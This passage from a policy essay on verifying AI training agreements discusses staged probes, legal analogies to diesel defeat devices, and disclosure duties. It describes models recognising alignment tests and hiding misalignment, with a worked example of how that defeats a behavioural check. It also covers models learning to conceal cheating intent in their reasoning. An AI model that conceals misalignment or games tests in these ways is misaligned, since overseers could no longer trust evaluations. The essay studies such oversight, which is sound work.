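The verifier can also test checkpoints of the full run, which takes no extra training. Tenfold steps are a bad choice for these tests because 90% of the compute comes between the last two. In all seven insecure-code runs that ended with a significant effect, the effect was not yet significant after 20% of the training. Tests at 1% and 10% would have found no significant effect, and the next test would have come only when the model was finished. Testing after every tenth of the run would give the verifier time to order a pause. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks,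 makes the same point about AI agreements in general. If a monitor finds a violation only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the finding comes too late to serve as a warning.

### When the model may recognise the test

The central difficulty with this approach is that each stage relies on the model's answers, and larger models may be better at recognising a test and hiding their misalignment. A test may find no effect in a small model because the misalignment hasn't developed yet, and none in a large model because the model hides it. Behavioural tests could therefore become unreliable at about the model size where the small probe stops being informative.

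Suppose the recipe has a true effect of 12 points on the 671-billion-parameter model, but the model recognises 80% of the questions as part of a test and answers those as the control model would. The measured effect is then 2.4 points, and the recipe passes, as it would whenever the model recognises more than 58% of the questions.

In its September 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model recognised many alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. That same month, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that training had made covert behaviour much rarer in two OpenAI models. But the training also made the models more aware of being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Developers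 have released more capable models since then, so a verifier should expect test recognition to be at least as large a problem now.

Checks on the training record don't depend on the model's cooperation, because a model can't change the fingerprints of its earlier checkpoints by behaving well. But the record only shows what the developer did, so the verifier still has to find out how the training affected the model.

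Internal measurements might help with that. The verifier could ask the model the same questions with and without suppressing the internal activity linked to test recognition, then repeat this with a control model. If the answers changed a lot only in the model trained with the recipe, that would be a reason to stop. However, the monitors described earlier had to be refitted for each new model using examples of known harmful training. Doing this at full size would mean deliberately creating the kind of model the agreement is meant to prevent.

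Earlier checkpoints could provide another clue, because misalignment might be visible before the model learns to hide it. If the measured effect rises to 6 points and then falls to 1 without any safety training, the verifier should suspect concealment. The verifier could also examine a random sample of the model's ordinary work, which contains no test for the model to recognise. Cankaya's monitoring system could supply such samples, although they might contain customers' private data. None of these methods is known to measure misalignment reliably in a model that is trying to hide it.

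### Cost and false alarms

The first objection to this much checking is usually its cost. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Repeating 1% of a run takes about 1% of its compute, so the larger expenses are likely to be trusted facilities, guards and inspectors.

Cankaya points out that a mismatch may come from cheating, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray that changed one bit. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will soon make the agreement collapse, but if developers can dismiss every mismatch as a fault, cheating becomes less risky. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

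### Trade secrets and military secrets

A recipe may be among a developer's most valuable secrets. Article IV forbids the agency to share information about a declared run unless it finds a violation. Baker and colleagues propose adding physical protection with a "trusted cluster", in which the verifier supplies and guards the computers while the developer controls what information leaves the building. That information could be as little as the word "pass" or "fail".

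Lawyers and engineers have also proposed replacing human inspectors with software. An article in Lawfare argues that inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can check that a program keeps and sends only what they agreed. It cites a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Those organisations were cooperating, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how well such a system would withstand attack by a rival state.

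A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else, so a developer could use one to show that a training step followed a committed recipe without disclosing the recipe. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that existing techniques would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a design that they estimate would add only 2% to 10%, with a proof of concept in about three years. They list 13 unsolved problems, and the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning after main training or models such as DeepSeek-V3 that use only some of their parameters for each token.

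A proof of this kind also can't replace the probe, because the verifier has to train a model with the actual recipe to run the probe. The developer could keep the recipe private during the full run but would still have to bring it to a trusted cluster for the probe.

Military data centres are harder to check, because even the amount and timing of their work may be secret. *Article VII* of MIRI's draft lets the agency adapt its methods to a site's importance for national security. If the agency still can't rule out prohibited training, the owner must switch the chips off and inspectors must check that they stay off. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes a less drastic option, based on a property that ordinary use of a model has and frontier training lacks. A state could use this property to show, without revealing what a site does, that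 the site does no frontier training. The method may not detect a short fine-tuning stage.

### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. A state that gets enough access to be reassured also learns how quickly its rival can mobilise computing power and where the bottlenecks are. The rival therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Better analysis can extract more evidence from the remaining data, but also more secrets, and future AI systems may find still more in stored records. The inspected state then has reason to offer even less access, while opponents of the agreement in the other state use the remaining doubt to demand more.

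Daley's example is a rule requiring states to declare large training runs. A recipe check would probably make the problem worse, because it requires the code and data as well as the amount of compute. Rerunning more segments of training would catch more substitutions, but it would also put more of the developer's checkpoints and data in the trusted cluster, where a security failure would expose them.

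Engineers also cannot decide alone how much checking is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

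He proposes ways to slow this cycle but doesn't expect them to end it. Monitoring systems should separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state check what was collected. Rival states should test the systems together before negotiating, and any later demand for more access should be based on tested evidence. For a recipe check, the states could plant undeclared training stages in practice runs and see how many the verifier finds. If the verifier finds nearly all of them by repeating 1% of the segments, it has little reason to demand 5%.

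## Writing the clause so that avoidance is itself a breach

A developer can declare a recipe truthfully, pass the probe, use the same recipe in the full run and still produce a badly misaligned model. The recipe with the logistic curve would do this, because its effect is 0.05 points at 8 billion parameters and 12 points at 671 billion. If the agreement prohibits only recipes that fail the probe, the developer has not breached it.

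The agreement could instead prohibit the harmful effect in the full run and treat the probe result as evidence of that effect. Lawmakers have faced similar problems with car emissions, tax and drugs. Nobody is known to have applied their solutions to training recipes, so the comparisons below are analogies.

### The European ban on defeat devices

*Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007), an EU emissions law for cars, prohibits defeat devices. It defines a defeat device as any "element of design" that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter in order to change how the emission controls work, and that makes those controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The law allows exceptions, mainly for devices the car needs to protect the engine from damage and to run safely.

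Volkswagen's original software was a clear case. It detected the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. Volkswagen admitted wrongdoing in 2015. By July 2022 the scandal had cost it more than 32 billion euros in refits, fines and legal costs, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

A later case was harder because the software wasn't designed to detect the test. It controlled a valve that sends exhaust gas back through the engine to reduce nitrogen oxides. After a Volkswagen update in 2017, the valve worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres, a range that included the laboratory test conditions. Outside that range, the gas flow fell gradually to zero.

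The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *GSMB Invest* (2022) that this was a defeat device. The software sensed temperature and altitude to adjust the valve, which satisfied the "purpose" part of the definition. The Court took normal use to mean real driving in the EU, where temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres are common. It was enough that the controls depended on conditions that were met in the test but often not in ordinary driving, and the Court didn't ask whether Volkswagen meant to deceive anyone.

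The Court also kept the exception for engine protection narrow. A device qualifies only if it prevents an immediate risk of damage that would make driving dangerous, and only if no other technical solution existed when the authorities approved it. Gradual clogging and high costs don't justify a device. A device that operates for most of the year can't qualify, because the exception would apply more often than the rule.

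In August 2025 the Court ruled that carmakers remain liable for unlawful devices even in officially approved vehicles, though national courts may cap a buyer's compensation at 15% of the price (Claims Journal, 2025). The same applies to devices added by a later software update (The Brussels Times, *Dieselgate*). By analogy, passing the probe would not excuse a harmful full run.

### The same words in an English court

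In July 2026, England's High Court read the definition much more narrowly in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). About 1.6 million people had brought claims against carmakers, and the judge, Sara Cockerill, examined 20 sample vehicles. She held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, and that its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better during the test. Proof that the controls worked less well on the road wasn't enough. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026), she declined to follow *GSMB Invest* because she thought it rested on a factual error and flawed reasoning.

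Most of the claims failed, but Cockerill found two devices unlawful. Constable (2026) describes them in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, a later judgment in the same litigation. One controlled the coolant temperature in a Mercedes. It operated in the air, oil and pressure conditions of the test, and a timer let it run slightly longer than the test. The other, a fuel injection method in some Peugeot and Citroën cars, ran during the most demanding part of the laboratory cycle but for only one second in a road test.

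Cockerill inferred the purpose of the Mercedes device partly from this close match with the test and partly from the lack of a credible explanation. A verifier could reason similarly about a recipe whose effect begins just beyond the longest training run in a published protocol. But the English reading can also cover a device that does no harm. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports her finding that the Mercedes device didn't make the emission controls less effective.

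The claimants calculate that they would have proved that 12 of the 20 vehicles had unlawful devices if Cockerill had accepted their broader definition. She refused them permission to appeal on 8 October 2026, so they must ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Their lawyers, Leigh Day, say in *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) that they intend to do so.

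The English reading would leave the biggest gap open for training recipes, because a recipe whose effect grows with model size doesn't sense anything and works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The clause should therefore leave out the words "senses" and "for the purpose of". The EU's rules for heavy vehicles have better wording, which doesn't mention sensing or purpose. *Article 3 Definitions*, from Regulation 595/2009, defines a "defeat strategy" as one that reduces the effectiveness of emission controls in conditions found in normal operation or outside the test.

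The two courts also disagreed about normal conditions. Cockerill limited them to temperatures of 3 to 30 °C and altitudes up to 600 metres, while the Court of Justice treated roads above 1,000 metres as normal. A training clause can largely avoid this dispute by defining normal conditions as the planned model size, run length and data that the developer has to declare. The developer knows these in advance, whereas a carmaker doesn't know where its customers will drive.

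### Purpose tests in tax law

Many tax treaties now contain a principal purpose test, which lets a government refuse a treaty benefit, such as a lower tax rate, if it is reasonable to conclude that getting the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement. The taxpayer can keep the benefit by establishing that it accords with the object and purpose of the treaty's provisions. The test appears in Article 29 of the OECD's model treaty and Article 7 of the 2016 multilateral convention that amended existing treaties.

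The tax authority therefore needs only facts from which a reasonable person would infer the purpose, not proof of what anyone thought. The burden then shifts to the taxpayer. Critics object that tax plays some part in most large cross-border investments, so the test could apply to ordinary business decisions, and companies can't easily tell in advance which ones.

The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, is harder to satisfy. It applies only if a tax advantage is one of the main purposes of an arrangement and the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The tax authority has to prove this, and must first ask an independent panel for its opinion. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, went against a company that had rewarded employees with gold bullion. The double use of "reasonable" protects taxpayers in doubtful cases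 but limits the rule to fairly extreme schemes.

A general rule can also fail because judges disagree about what the underlying law is meant to achieve. In *Canada v. Alta Energy Luxembourg* (2021), a company set up in Luxembourg claimed a treaty exemption from Canadian tax on a gain of more than $380 million. Canada's anti-avoidance rule applied only to abuse of the treaty, and the majority of the Supreme Court found no abuse because the treaty's negotiators had chosen to offer the exemption. At the time, the treaty had no principal purpose test. A training clause should therefore state its aim, which is to keep the effect in the full run below the pass mark.

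A purpose test also suits recipes badly because passing the probe is a principal purpose of almost every developer who tries it in advance, including those who remove harmful data in order to pass. A clause that prohibited designing a recipe to pass would therefore prohibit removing harmful data for that purpose, which the agreement is meant to encourage.

### Similarity tests in drug law

The US Federal Analogue Act of 1986 deals with chemists who slightly alter a prohibited drug to make one that isn't on the list. A substance counts as an analogue if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two strictest schedules. Most courts also require a substantially similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or evidence that the seller claimed or intended such an effect. If the substance is meant for human consumption, the law then treats it as a drug in the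 strictest schedule.

In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a case about "bath salts", the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove the defendant knew either that the law controlled the substance or what the substance was, including the features that make it an analogue. The Court added that this requirement reduces vagueness, since people who know those facts have some warning.

"Substantially similar" has no agreed scientific measure, and experts often disagree about it. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado found the Act unconstitutionally vague as applied to one drug, partly because the government's own chemists had disagreed. Most later challenges failed, but prosecutors still have to argue similarity case by case, so Congress has also banned some whole families of chemicals. In 2025 it permanently placed fentanyl-related substances in the strictest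 schedule, under a definition that specifies which changes to the molecule count.

Similarity is even less reliable for recipes. Insecure and secure code look much alike but affect a large model very differently, while insecure code and medical advice look different but can both cause misalignment. Resemblance to a tainted method is a good reason to order a larger probe, but not to ban a recipe, especially when the verifier can measure the effect directly.

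### A sample clause

The following clause borrows the attention to effects from emissions law and the shifting burden of proof from tax treaties:

> No developer may use a training recipe whose effect in the full run exceeds the pass mark, even if the recipe passed its probe and regardless of the developer's purpose. If a further probe closer to the declared conditions of the full run shows an effect above the pass mark, the verifier must treat the recipe as a tainted method unless the developer proves that the effect in the full run will not exceed the pass mark. Before the first probe, the developer must disclose every probe run it has made of the recipe and its variants, and all it knows about how the effect changes with model size, training length, starting model and data. A developer in breach must stop the run and hand over every copy of the model. It faces a penalty only if it failed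 to disclose this information, or if it knew or should have known that the effect would exceed the pass mark.

The table compares this wording with the three older approaches, read literally, in three cases.

| Case | English defeat-device test | Purpose test | Similarity test | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer hides the fact that a recipe is harmful only in large models | Probably no breach | Breach, if the facts reveal the purpose | Breach only if it resembles a listed method | Breach, with a penalty |
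| An honest recipe turns out to be harmful at scale | No breach | No breach | Breach only if it resembles a listed method | The run stops without a penalty |
| A developer picks the safest of 60 variants, and it stays below the pass mark at scale | No breach | Possible breach, unless the developer can justify it | Breach if it resembles a listed method | No breach |

In the hidden-condition case, a probe on a guarded 235-billion-parameter model would very probably expose the logistic-curve recipe. The verifier can then stop the full run without explaining how the developer designed the recipe. Only a penalty requires evidence of what the developer knew. If nobody permits a probe of that size, the clause still prohibits the recipe, but the verifier cannot detect it early.

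The honest developer in the second case loses a model and the compute used to train it. That is a heavy loss for a developer who did nothing wrong, but letting them keep the model would defeat the agreement. Staged testing can limit the loss by stopping the recipe before the developer has used most of the compute.

In the third case, the full run must stop if the chosen variant's effect there exceeds the pass mark. Whether the developer faces a penalty depends on what it should have known. The best of 60 results is partly luck, so a competent developer should retest the chosen variant with new seeds and tell the verifier about the other 59. A developer who did both, and had no sign of trouble at larger sizes, shouldn't face a penalty.

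### Strict liability and the burden of proof

Under strict liability, a person is responsible for a prohibited result even if they neither intended it nor were careless. The sample clause uses strict liability to stop a run but requires fault for a penalty. European courts have faced a similar question about fault. CarSifu reports in *EU court rules Mercedes-Benz owes drivers compensation* that Germany's federal court had refused damages to a Mercedes buyer because it required intent, and that an adviser to the Court of Justice argued negligence should be enough.

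Strict penalties would lead developers to invest more in testing, and the verifier wouldn't have to prove what anyone knew. But strict penalties also reward concealment. If the chance of detection is 10%, a penalty must be nine times the gain to deter evasion. An honest developer who reported an accidental breach would certainly pay that penalty, while one who said nothing would have a 90% chance of paying nothing. Exempting developers who report promptly removes this incentive.

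If a rule requires actual knowledge, developers can evade it by not finding out. For example, a company might never test its recipe on a model larger than the reference model. Adding "should have known" prevents this only if the protocol specifies what a careful developer does, such as testing at several sizes and at twice the declared length. Developers could also ask an independent panel for a ruling in advance, which would make the standard less vague.

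The verifier may struggle to prove the effect after a full run, because nobody has trained a control model of that size. For a short fine-tuning recipe, the verifier can train one afterwards. The control run for the 671-billion-parameter example takes about 15 chip-hours and is much safer than repeating the recipe. But if the difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of 4 points, a single pair must differ by at least 11.6 points to establish with 95% confidence that the true effect exceeds 5 points. A recipe with a 12-point effect would meet that threshold only about half the time. For changes to a model's main training, the control would need as much compute as the full run.

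English claimants met the same difficulty with cars, which are far easier to test. Cockerill held that they would have to prove that a device reduced effectiveness, usually with test data, while the manufacturers would have to prove that any exception applied. She found none of the methods for isolating a device's effect entirely satisfactory.

The sample clause shifts the burden to the developer earlier. Once the verifier produces one probe that exceeds the pass mark under conditions closer to the full run, the developer must answer it. With seven pairs of runs, a recipe with a true effect of 3 points would wrongly trigger this duty about 9% of the time. The developer could respond by paying for 28 new pairs under the verifier's supervision, which would wrongly exceed 5 points only 0.4% of the time. For a short recipe at 235 billion parameters, the new pairs would take about 300 chip-hours.

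The developer could answer with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The safety case would have to explain why the effect won't grow between the largest probe and the full run. The developer should not have to prove that no conceivable condition could make a recipe harmful, because nobody could do that.

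### Duties to disclose

The verifier can prove a breach of a disclosure duty more easily than a 12-point effect. If a developer's computers contain an unreported probe result, the omission is a breach even if the recipe turns out to be harmless.

American car regulation shows how to write such a duty. According to ICCT (2016), US manufacturers must disclose every auxiliary emission control device, whether or not they consider it a defeat device, so they can't leave one out by classifying it as harmless. EU rules also required manufacturers to explain how exhaust gas recirculation worked at low temperatures and how this affected emissions, as *GSMB Invest* records. A developer should likewise report every run, including those that showed no effect or that it doesn't regard as evidence of a scale problem.

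A developer might respond to a disclosure duty by running fewer tests, since it can't disclose results it doesn't have. The protocol therefore needs to require a minimum set of tests as well as disclosure of their results. A developer could also bury one worrying result among thousands of files. Requiring a summary of the average effect and the number of runs at each model size would make that harder. Disclosure should continue during the full run, because the developer may learn about an effect only after clearance.

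### Protecting insiders

Insiders may be the only people who know that a developer discarded 59 variants of a recipe or saw a warning at a larger model size. Whistleblowers matter most when no permitted probe would reveal the effect. If ten employees know about such a recipe and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 40%, assuming they decide independently. A penalty of 1.5 times the gain would then be enough to deter evasion.

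Employees who report a breach need protection from more than dismissal, because they may have signed a secrecy agreement and the recipe may be a trade secret or a state secret. The international agreement should let them give the relevant records to the verifier without liability and without going through their own government, which may own the data centre. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, already prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. But a state law can't protect someone who reveals another country's military project, so the international agreement might have to offer asylum.

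Rewarding whistleblowers could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Rewards may also encourage false or premature reports, so a report should lead to an inspection or a new probe, never to an automatic finding of guilt.

### A short list of forbidden practices

An outcome test works poorly when training has taught the model to hide the outcome. The agreement could therefore also prohibit a few practices that make tests or monitoring less reliable, whatever the probe shows. This would meet Hernandez's demand for rules that apply before any harm occurs.

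One candidate is OpenAI's statement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders don't see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's earlier paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) found that a model penalised for showing an intention to cheat in its reasoning could learn to hide the intention and keep cheating. Graders that see only the answer put less pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning.

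A ban on showing the chain of thought to graders is fairly easy to check, since inspectors can read the training code to see what each grader receives. They don't have to measure misalignment or establish the developer's purpose. But developers could get round a literal version of the rule by giving the grader a summary of the reasoning, or by deleting examples with suspicious reasoning before a later round of training. The rule should therefore cover any training signal that depends on the content of the chain of thought, including filtering. This broader wording would be harder to apply and would also prohibit some well-meant safety training, so the verifier would need a way to approve exceptions. OpenAI's statement describes a voluntary practice, and the benefit of making it compulsory for every developer is uncertain.

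The list could also prohibit training on the verifier's secret questions, rewarding a model for behaving differently when it detects a test, and altering the records of private probes. Each of these undermines the evidence the outcome test depends on. The list should stay short because developers could try to get around any entry by relabelling the practice, which is what an outcome test is meant to prevent. A recipe that avoids all the listed practices would still have to pass the probe.
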